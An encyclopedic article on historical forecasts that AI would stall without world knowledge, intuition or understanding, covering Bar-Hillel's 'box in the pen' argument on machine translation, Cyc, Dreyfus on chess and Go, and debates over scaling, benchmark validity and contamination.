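# Forecasts that AI would stall without common sense, understanding or reasoning

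## What a forecast pegged to a missing ability claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people do by thinking, such as translating a text, playing chess or holding a conversation. People have made forecasts about its progress since the field began. Many forecasts give a date, as when the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Others name a condition that must be met first. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, noted that computers translated poorly, and he thought they would not produce first-rate translations until they had "some primitive notion" of the meaning of the text. Muehlhauser (2016) collected both remarks in a study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

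Shannon's remark is an early *pegged forecast*, a prediction that AI will not reach some outcome until it gains a named ability it now lacks. Later forecasters have pegged their predictions to world knowledge, common sense, understanding or reasoning. A prominent current example concerns *language models*, neural networks that developers train to predict text and often train further to answer, reason or act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the view of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, that such models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack world models (internal representations of how the world behaves), grounding in the senses and the ability to plan.

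### The parts of the forecast

A forecast pegged to a missing ability has four parts, though forecasters seldom write them all down. The *named ability* is what the forecaster thinks AI lacks. The *blocked outcome* is what cannot happen without that ability. The *proxy test* is a task that people take as evidence of the ability, such as picking the right sense of "pen" in a sentence about a toy box in a pen. The *time horizon* is how long the forecaster expects the block to last. Shannon named an ability (some grasp of meaning) and an outcome (first-rate translation). He proposed no test for the ability, and about timing he said only that the step was formidable and might take some time and significant innovation.

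A forecast of this kind is easier to test when judges can observe the outcome without first deciding whether the system has the ability. Bilingual readers, for example, can grade a translation without deciding whether the machine understood the text. Human-level intelligence is a worse choice of outcome because most people take the phrase to include planning. A system that cannot plan falls short by definition, so the substantive part of LeCun's forecast is his further claim that language models will not acquire planning.

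Some forecasters name an idea that people lack rather than an ability that machines lack. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) cites the physicist David Deutsch for the claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamental new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. In 1984, *Fortune* magazine reported a similar view from the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, who thought significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming. Most forecasts pegged to a missing ability claim both that machines lack the ability and that people lack the idea that would supply it.

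### Turing on "various disabilities"

Alan Turing described the simplest form of this claim in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). One of the objections to thinking machines he listed comes from critics who accept everything machines can do so far but say that nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X include having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

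Turing observed that the critics usually offered no support for their claims, and he guessed that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each made for a narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English. He attributed many of the supposed limits to small storage. He thought that criticizing a machine for lacking diversity of behaviour just meant criticizing its lack of storage capacity, and until shortly before he wrote, storage for even a thousand digits had been rare.

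Other objections on the list seemed to Turing to be disguised objections about consciousness. If someone described how a machine could do X, the critic would find the method "rather base", whatever it was, so no performance could count as X.

This diagnosis is shrewd, but it shows only that the critics lacked good grounds, not that X will arrive. The record of existing machines is also decent evidence about the next few years, even if it is poor evidence about "never". Some abilities on the list are easier to test than others. An examiner can check whether a machine learns from experience, but it is much less clear how anyone would check whether it enjoys strawberries.

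Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator, exchanging typed messages, tries to tell a machine from a person. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

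### Dates, impossibility and the meaning of words

Turing's prediction about the game gives an outcome and a date, and it does not depend on any missing ability. Such forecasts are easy to score when the date comes. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. A dated forecast is still hard to score if its outcome is vague. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage as his twenty-year forecast, Simon expected people to keep their advantage in some manual jobs and in face-to-face service, so it is uncertain what he thought machines would have done by 1980.

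A claim of impossibility in principle has no "until" in it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches the general intelligence of people, is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and in their view nobody can construct an adequate model of a human being in an open environment. Part of the case is statistical. A learning program minimises its average error on past examples:

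R̂<sub>n</sub>(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

Here f is the program's rule for turning an input x<sub>i</sub> into an answer, y<sub>i</sub> is the correct answer and ℓ measures the error. This average reliably predicts later error only if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour never meets that condition, and that a good test result therefore guarantees nothing about later performance.

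The weak step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the move from "no guarantee" to "impossible". A system can do well without a guarantee, and people also act on limited experience of a changing world. Turing made a related reply to an older mathematical objection, which rested on proofs that any given computer must fail on certain questions. He noted that critics had only asserted that the human intellect is free of such limits. Whether or not Landgrebe and Smith are right, their claim differs from a forecast that AI will stall "until" it gains some ability. They hold that no new ability or idea will help, while a forecaster who writes "until" concedes that machines could succeed.

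Other claims are about what a word means. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions to produce the replies that a fluent program would give. Searle concluded that neither the man nor the program understands Chinese. Armstrong and colleagues stress that Searle put no limit on what such a program could do. People can therefore disagree about his conclusion and still expect exactly the same machines. Armstrong and colleagues count a statement as a prediction only if some future observation could show it to be wrong. By that standard, the Chinese room on its own is not a prediction, although they do draw testable predictions from the intuitions around it.

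### The argument for waiting

Behind most pegged forecasts stands an argument with three premises.

1. The outcome requires the ability.
2. Present systems lack the ability.
3. Present methods will not produce the ability, however far developers scale them.

The conclusion is that the outcome has to wait for a new idea, which follows if the premises are true. Premises 1 and 2 together imply only that the outcome has not happened yet, so the claim about the future comes from premise 3.

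*Scaling* means improving a model with more data, more computation and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), without a new kind of design. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the regularity that makes scaling attractive. If developers increase all three in the right proportions, the model's predictions of text improve smoothly according to a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by roughly the same fraction. The law is about predicting text, and the dispute is over whether better prediction eventually brings planning or common sense with it.

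According to Sarma and colleagues, those who think scaling is enough reply that the scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and that there is no principled reason to expect them to fail at any particular size. Sceptics answer that a model can produce fluent text without understanding it. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) adds that people learn from a few examples and form abstractions, while language models need vast amounts of data and seem to store a great many special cases instead. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that training on human concepts leaves a system unable to form new ones from raw data. It also lists shortages of hardware, money and data among the things that could stop scaling. A stall caused by such shortages would not confirm premise 3, because it would not show what a larger model could have done.

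Sarma and colleagues suggest checking whether the gains from training runs that cost $10 billion or more carry over to causal inference, long, multi-step problems, and tasks unlike anything in training. They chose these tests because both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising.

"Present methods" is also ambiguous. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) distinguishes people who would scale current designs from those who favor *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Another group, including LeCun, would replace the underlying design with one built around world models. If a reasoning model acquires the ability a forecast named, one judge will sincerely call that an extension of present methods, and another will just as sincerely call it the new idea the forecaster was waiting for. The same ambiguity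 appeared in 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote about what a "digital computer" could not do. Muehlhauser, who read the whole report, concludes that Dreyfus meant a digital computer programmed with the techniques of the day.

The argument also doesn't yield a date. A new idea may turn up next month or in fifty years, and *From AGI to ASI* calls forecasts beyond such a change of paradigm "quite vacuous". LeCun estimates that human-level AI will take several years, if not a decade, with a long tail beyond that, but this is a separate judgement about the pace of research. Some sceptics add that present systems cannot invent the design that would replace them. This matters a good deal for timing, because if they could, they might help find the missing idea sooner.

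### How the argument can fail

The claim "no outcome until the ability" is false only if the outcome arrives without the ability. Chess came close to being such a case. Many of the first AI researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour, but the first programs to beat every human player could do little besides play chess. A critic who says that a machine achieved some later success without understanding is describing another such case. If the critic is right, the success did not require understanding, and premise 1 was false.

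Another possibility is that scaling supplies the missing ability. In that case, the forecaster was right that the ability was missing and needed, but wrong about how long it would take to arrive. Turing anticipated this case in his remark about storage. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) described the question as open for the neural networks of that time. Researchers disagreed about whether more layers and more training data could produce understanding or whether "something more fundamental is missing".

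Another problem is that a system can pass the proxy test without having the ability. The usual proxy test in AI is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the benchmark GSM8K as an example. Its designers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, so they set grade-school word problems and counted the answers that exactly matched the correct ones. A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after. Names can mislead, and in 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned colleagues against labelling part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether anyone was still convinced that it understood. Mitchell extends the warning to benchmarks with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in the title.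 By 2021 machines had outscored people on several of these, in many cases with the help of shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the questions that give away the answer.

A model can also pass a test by remembering its items. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), developers collect the benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the problems, and some add the items on purpose to raise a score. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small language model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.47 per cent on six benchmarks. Trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.27 per cent. It reached 61.18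 per cent with 1.2 million clean examples and no leaked items, so a high score does not prove that a model was trained on the test.

Landgrebe and Smith rely heavily on contamination to discount the benchmark record, but one of their main examples shows that a benchmark can also understate ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Its staff had found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which inflates scores. They had also audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. Of these, 59.4 per cent had material flaws, including tests that rejected correct repairs and so made capable systems look worse than they were.

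Finally, there may be no observation that would show whether a system has the missing ability. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) makes this complaint about critics who named common sense as the missing ingredient without a clear idea of what it would mean for a system to have it. Test designers also have trouble defining what they measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78.2 per cent defined what they measured, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising scores are no evidence that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence, because available benchmarks do not cover all of them. This position is consistent and may well be right, but anyone who holds it should describe a test that would count as evidence.

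Forecasters *operationalize* an ability by replacing the word for it with an observation that different judges would record in the same way. They can then write *resolution criteria*, the rules that decide whether the forecast came true, and attach a probability. A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A forecast about whether a machine will have common sense cannot be scored this way until judges can agree on whether it does.

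## World knowledge: machine translation and the missing encyclopedia

Three years before Shannon's remark about translation, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a stronger forecast. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he wrote that he believed he had an almost complete demonstration that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". High quality meant output as good as that of "an average qualified translator", with nobody correcting it. The paper surveyed a field he had helped to start. He reckoned that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. By the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers, many of them aiming for fully automatic translation of high quality, and spent about three million dollars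 a year.

### "The box was in the pen"

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), an appendix to the survey, starts its argument with a short passage in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same, except by an ad hoc trick that would fail on the next example.

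Readers can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and the passage doesn't state this. Bar-Hillel was attacking an idea from Warren Weaver's 1949 memorandum, which had prompted much of the early research. Weaver suggested that a reader can work out a word's meaning from enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only of intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. A machine without that knowledge could process the whole book and still not have the size of a playpen.

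Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they couldn't give the machine the knowledge. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which was "utterly chimerical". The facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them.

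The infinite number of facts is less of an obstacle than it sounds, although Dreyfus later emphasized it too. A single rule for comparing numbers yields all the facts about the chairs, and Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might make the same inferences. His better point was that nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to make them in the same circumstances as a person.

Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how many possible translations a program rules out. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three renderings for each of the other four cuts the number to 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), which looks like nearly all of the work. Bar-Hillel called this an instance of the "80% fallacy". He argued that the remaining 20 per cent would take many times the effort of the first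 80, and that a few per cent would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

The two texts make three claims that can come out differently:

1. No program can pick the right sense of "pen" in the passage.
2. Fully automatic translation of high quality will not arrive in the foreseeable future or, in the stronger version, ever.
3. A translation service that matches a qualified human translator must employ a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's draft, and for more than polish.

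Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and he was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he thought that as long as they occurred sometimes, the post-editor was necessary. This doesn't follow from the standard he set in the survey, where he said that he was comparing averages only. Human translators make mistakes too, so a machine that mistranslated some of these sentences could still match the average translator if it made fewer mistakes elsewhere. His claim therefore depends on the frequency he did not know.

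### Masterman's reply

Bar-Hillel had circulated the argument in a report in February 1959, and Margaret Masterman, a philosopher at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, answered it that May in *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (Masterman 1959). Her first objection was to the example. She said that English speakers did not understand the sentence when they heard it. Bar-Hillel had produced it by reversing an ordinary sentence, "The pen is in the box", and she doubted that anyone had ever asserted the result.

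She then listed four conditions that a counter-example to machine translation had to meet. It had to come from a real text and not from a logician, least of all one writing in a foreign language. It needed at least a page of its natural context. People had to be able to understand it, since some simple sentences defeat every translator (she suggested trying "he shot the wrong woman" in French). And it had to expose an inconsistency in the translation method, not just a gap.

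Masterman's own method used a thesaurus, which groups words by topic. She advised turning the machine "not into a mathematician, but into a sociologist". To show how her method might handle the passage, she wrote a longer setting for it, a pompous lecture by a child psychiatrist in which a mother tidies John's box into his play-pen. A program that counted the most frequent words and phrases would find "pen", "play-pen" and "in the pen", and could then fix the meaning of "pen" at its first occurrence and keep it throughout.

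Strictly speaking, this avoids the problem, because once the word "play-pen" is in the text, translation no longer requires knowing the size of anything. But it does support Masterman's suspicion that real texts often contain clues that a logician's three-line example leaves out. She could find no natural example of a sentence turned round in Bar-Hillel's way, but she offered a harder case, the opening paragraph of Caesar's *Gallic War*, and did not believe that any existing program could translate it.

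### From rules to language models

The systems were weak for decades. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding collapsed. The systems that survived used dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. They were useful for getting the gist of a document or producing drafts for people to correct, much as Bar-Hillel had recommended.

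Around 1990 researchers at IBM tried another approach, with the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament in English and French as their material. Given a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e that maximised

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor measures how plausible e is as English, and the second measures how likely f is as a translation of e. The program estimated both by counting. Google launched a statistical service in 2006 and began to replace it with neural networks in 2016. These networks use the whole sentence, and later ones the whole document, to choose each word. By September 2026 the field had "almost fully transitioned" to language models, according to *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere about its own translation model.

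Bar-Hillel had considered statistical methods and argued that a machine should never choose a translation by frequency alone. Some groups already wanted to print the most frequent translation of an ambiguous word and accept a text that read smoothly but was only "95%" reliable. He thought this was dangerous because the smooth prose would hide the mistakes from the reader.

Weaver's idea about context turned out to be workable when combined with an enormous quantity of other text. Bar-Hillel was right that the passage about the pen does not contain the knowledge needed to interpret it. Language models also draw on text in which people put toys in playpens and writing pens in pockets, so nobody had to compile the encyclopedia.

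### How the claims turned out

The claim about the sentence is false, since current language models read the pen as a playpen. Their success on this one example is weak evidence of a wider ability, because the passage and its answer have been in print since 1960 and were probably in the models' training data. Models still make mistakes on new examples of the same kind. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." As with the pen, the correct reading depends on a fact the sentence doesn't state, in this case that only men can hold a men's record. Leading models translate "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses.

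That benchmark is close to a modern version of Bar-Hillel's 1960 offer to produce Russian sentences that any program of the near future would mistranslate. Zouhar and colleagues invited people to submit texts that machines mistranslate, and collected 3,456 of them in 109 languages. They accepted an example only if all but two of up to ten models failed on it and a correct human translation existed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passes between 37 and 44 per cent of the evaluation set, depending on which model checks the answers. Of the examples, 946 involve words with several meanings.

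The score is low largely because of how the organisers chose the examples, and they describe the benchmark as a stress test that does not estimate typical quality. Contributors needed about ten attempts to find each acceptable example. The benchmark also fails Masterman's first two conditions, because contributors could invent their sentences and the typical text is only twenty words long.

Each example comes with rules describing the mistake to avoid. In a further experiment, Zouhar and colleagues showed these rules to several models before they translated, and the average pass rate rose from 7.3 to 89.8 per cent. When the models had to write such rules themselves first, it reached only 13.0 per cent. Some of the gain is trivial, because a rule may give away the meaning of the word. Still, the models could usually produce the right translation, but mostly failed to recognise the trap without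 help. This is close to Bar-Hillel's point about inference, that a system may have a fact available and still not use it when it is needed.

He was right in 1960 that high-quality automatic translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future. It is harder to say that he was right for the reason he gave. The systems of the following decades also made mistakes in grammar and word order that had nothing to do with world knowledge, so their failure does not show that a lack of it held them back.

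The stronger version, that such translation would never come, can be tested against the annual contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs. The texts were real and mostly recent, and the organisers favoured difficult ones in the news, speech and social media categories. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. Human translations, available for 15 pairs, finished in the top group in only six. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best or joint-best machine in 14 pairs, and by the organisers' count it equalled or beat the human translation in ten of those.

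| Language pair | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The Maasai result is a reason for caution about the method, because a professional translation that scores 9.6 out of 100 suggests a problem with the translation or the judging. Kocmi and colleagues add that not all the professional translations went through the checks that a sworn or published translation gets, and that the rankings may partly reflect annotators' taste in style. Neither caveat makes Bar-Hillel's "never" correct. His standard was the average qualified translator, and a machine working alone has met it for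 Russian, German and several other target languages, though by 2025 none had met it for Icelandic or Estonian.

These results also refute the claim about post-editors as he worded it, at least for the languages in which unedited output equals human work. A weaker claim, that a human editor still improves the result, has better support. The 2026 contest included translations people wrote from scratch and machine drafts people corrected. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the entries with an automatic quality measure. The corrected drafts had an average rank of 1.3 and came first or second in every language pair that included them. The translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, behind many machine systems.

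Automatic measures can be wrong, however. In 2026 the organisers had no human translations for ten language pairs. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built substitutes, described in *In the Blind*, by having seven models translate each document and using automatic scores to choose among the results. In their first version, 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents appeared to be in the wrong language. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Fluent text had scored higher than correct text. After the team fixed this, human judges rated the substitutes level with the strongest entries when the chosen draft came from a leading model, and up to 17 points lower when it did not.

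Human readers miss mistakes too. Zouhar and colleagues asked bilingual annotators to score translations of a sample of the difficult examples before and after seeing what the traps were. The human translations' score rose from 81.4 to 90.8, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 77.0 to 68.1. The same people had written the rules and the human translations, which favours the human translations, but the change fits Bar-Hillel's warning that smooth prose conceals mistakes.

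The "80% fallacy" was half right. The last part of the work took, and still takes, far more effort than the first. Cohere's researchers found that after the first stage of training, their model translated more than 90 per cent of the training documents without major errors, so they had to search for hard documents that it could still learn from. But models can satisfy nearly 90 per cent of the rules on an adversarial test when given the rules, so there is little reason to think that no conceivable effort could fix the remaining errors.

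### Cyc: writing the encyclopedia by hand

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to build the kind of encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. He agreed that programs failed because they lacked everyday knowledge, but concluded that people should supply it. His project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), began at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Staff would write down common sense in a formal language, one statement at a time. Two examples are that people stop buying things after they die and that a container is larger than its contents. A separate program, the inference engine, would combine the statements to draw conclusions.

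Lenat made an optimistic forecast that AI would advance once programs had the world knowledge they lacked. He planned for about ten years of work, after which, by the mid-1990s, Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn mainly by reading. He expected progress to speed up from there, because a program that already understood most of a text could work out the rest. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

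Cyc passed that size, but the expected period of rapid learning from text never began, and people went on writing most of the knowledge by hand. Cyc held about a million statements by 1994 and about 24.5 million by 2017, after well over 1,000 person-years of work. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, found paying customers in government and business.

Lenat's forecast was specific enough to fail clearly, which is to his credit. It is less clear which of his assumptions was wrong. Perhaps 24.5 million statements were too few, or logical statements were the wrong form for this kind of knowledge. Adding facts also makes it harder to get a machine to draw the relevant inference at the right moment, which is the problem Bar-Hillel had identified. Lenat was right that a machine could acquire much of its knowledge of the world by reading, but he thought people would first have to write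 down a large part of it by hand. Language models learned from text without that step.

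## Intuition: Dreyfus on chess, Go and language

Lenat blamed the weakness of programs on missing knowledge, which he thought people could write down. Twenty years earlier, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that people do not play chess or follow a conversation by applying facts and rules, so giving programs more of them would not be enough. He made the case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He asked how far a digital computer could get with games, simple problems, sentences and visual patterns, and left aside whether machines could love or be conscious.

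Dreyfus found that work on games, problem solving and translation had succeeded early and then stagnated, while work on pattern recognition had started late and soon stalled. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a chess program he wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice.

### What Dreyfus thought computers lacked

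Dreyfus blamed the stagnation on the lack of three human forms of information processing, which together cover much of what people call intuition. One is *fringe consciousness*, the awareness of things outside the focus of attention, such as a ticking clock that people notice only when it stops. Dreyfus quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who notices an undefended rook and only then works through moves and replies. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Simon supposed that players count out unconsciously before they notice anything. Dreyfus asked why the player would stop halfway and continue slowly and consciously if the unconscious counting was fast and accurate.

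Dreyfus also thought programs lacked the human ability to tell the essential from the inessential. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its solutions to logic problems by ignoring minor changes to a formula. But they had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before they described the program. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight, and people had done it.

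Finally, people have *ambiguity tolerance*, meaning they make a phrase only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when said to a child in a crowd and "stand one mile away" when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Dreyfus also relied on Bar-Hillel's argument about the pen for this point.

He then argued that no digital program could make up for these abilities:

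- Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past performance, but an allergy to goldenrod might decide the race. A machine that checks every possible factor never finishes, and one that leaves some out will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.
- A program that has to find the essential facts needs another program to tell it what counts as essential, and that program needs another, without end.
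- The meaning of a word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings depend on it. A machine that must fix every meaning exactly can never start.

### Four areas and a boundary

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas according to whether they need these abilities. The table below shortens his own.

| Area | Games | Other activities | Kind of program |
|---|---|---|---|
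| I. Associationistic | Naming countries by their last letter | Word-by-word translation | Decision tree, list search |
| II. Non-formal | Riddles | Translating a natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None |
| III. Simple formal | Nim, checkers | Reading a typed page | Algorithm, or a limit on the growth of the search |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, Go | Recognising complex patterns in noise | Rules of thumb that prune the search |

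Dreyfus expected progress in area III, called area II "totally intractable" and thought that area IV would yield only to a small extent. To a colleague who saw no evidence that machines were close to any limit, he answered that the field's recent troubles pointed to gaps between kinds of intelligent activity and suggested "that the boundary is near". Twenty pages earlier he had written only that the boundary "may be near". He meant his arguments about horses and words to show that a boundary exists, and relied on the recent slowdown as evidence that it was near.

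Dreyfus concluded that significant developments in areas II and IV would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain. He tied this forecast to three named abilities, but gave no time horizon and did not explain what would count as a significant development.

### Two objections

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied with a long, angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that people betting on horses also overlook decisive facts, and argued that Dreyfus was therefore asking machines for superhuman intelligence.

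Papert also rejected Dreyfus's distinction between checkers and chess, because he thought the two games differed only in degree. Dreyfus had written that in checkers a program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Even with only five choices at each turn, that is 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 95 trillion sequences, and a computer checking a million per second would need three years. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade and never asked what a machine with a million times the capacity might do.

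The philosopher Bernard Williams made a different objection when he reviewed Dreyfus's later book *What Computers Can't Do* in The New York Review of Books. Williams argued that solving a complex problem already involves telling the essential from the inessential, so saying that machines cannot do this only repeats that they cannot solve the problem, without explaining why. "Zeroing in" might instead mean a particular experience, in which the situation seems to arrange itself. Williams thought a machine may well never have that experience, but that Dreyfus had not shown that a machine needs it.

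Williams's distinction affects scoring because any successful machine has the ability if judges define it by what it accomplishes, but success doesn't show whether a machine has it if they define it as an experience. It is more useful to examine how the machine succeeds, especially whether any part of it does what Dreyfus thought zeroing in did.

### Chess

In 1967 Dreyfus lost badly to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, in a game that Papert had arranged. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game beside Dreyfus's words, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, and the sentence does read that way in context. Papert then asked whether Mac Hack was a significant development. If it was not, the boundary of what computers could do lay beyond ordinary competent play, and researchers who hoped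 to reach that level were not deluding themselves. If it was, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary was unreliable.

Mac Hack used explicit rules to select plausible moves and then searched only those. Papert cautiously compared this selection to zeroing in. Mac Hack was the kind of program Dreyfus had listed for area IV, and it went further than he expected.

On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by two games to one with three draws. The year before, McDermott had told his students that this was many years away. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) he admitted his mistake but agreed with those who denied that the machine was intelligent.

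The next day Dreyfus appeared on the American television program The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. He called the result "brute force" in a domain cut off from everyday life, and said he had never claimed that computers couldn't play chess. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused him of moving the goal posts. The 1965 paper only partly supports Dreyfus's defense. In it he granted that a machine could in principle calculate every line of a finite game, but he also wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". For chess, this has been false in practice since the 2000s, when the best programs became too strong for any human to beat.

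Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. By Newell, Shaw and Simon's estimate, a person considers fewer than 100 before making a move. In an essay quoted by Boing Boing (2007), Dennett argued that the difference is smaller than it looks, because Kasparov's brain is also "a massively parallel search engine", with excellent ways of avoiding unlikely branches. But Dreyfus and Simon disagreed about how a brain avoids those branches. Deep Blue reached champion level largely without this ability, because its speed made up for its crude selection.

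Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had made a clearer forecast about chess than Dreyfus. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess, and Hofstadter conceded the point as early as February 1996, when a previous version of the machine had won a single game against Kasparov. He told *The New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realised that it didn't, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. He still held that the machine did not think.

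### Go

Deep Blue's method does not work well for Go. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a simple formula for judging who is ahead. Strong players often say a move looks right. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described the system in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They trained one neural network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict the next move, and improved it by having it play against versions of itself. They trained a second network to estimate, from a position alone, who would win. During a game, the program repeatedly explored the move a with the highest value of

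Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the lines already explored after move a, and P(a) is the probability the first network assigned to that move before any search. N is the number of explorations so far, N(a) is the number that began with move a, and c is a constant. The search rarely explores a move with a tiny P(a) unless the other moves turn out badly.

This is close to Dreyfus's description of a chess master. The first network zeros in and the search counts out. Nobody wrote the network's preferences as rules, and AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its first match against a professional than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In functional terms, the machine gained the ability Dreyfus described. He had described expert play better than Simon had, but he was wrong that a digital computer could not do it.

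Later work on chess separated intuition from counting out possible moves. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network to choose moves without looking ahead, and it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. Its training data came from a conventional program that does search, so counting out still helped to produce its intuition.

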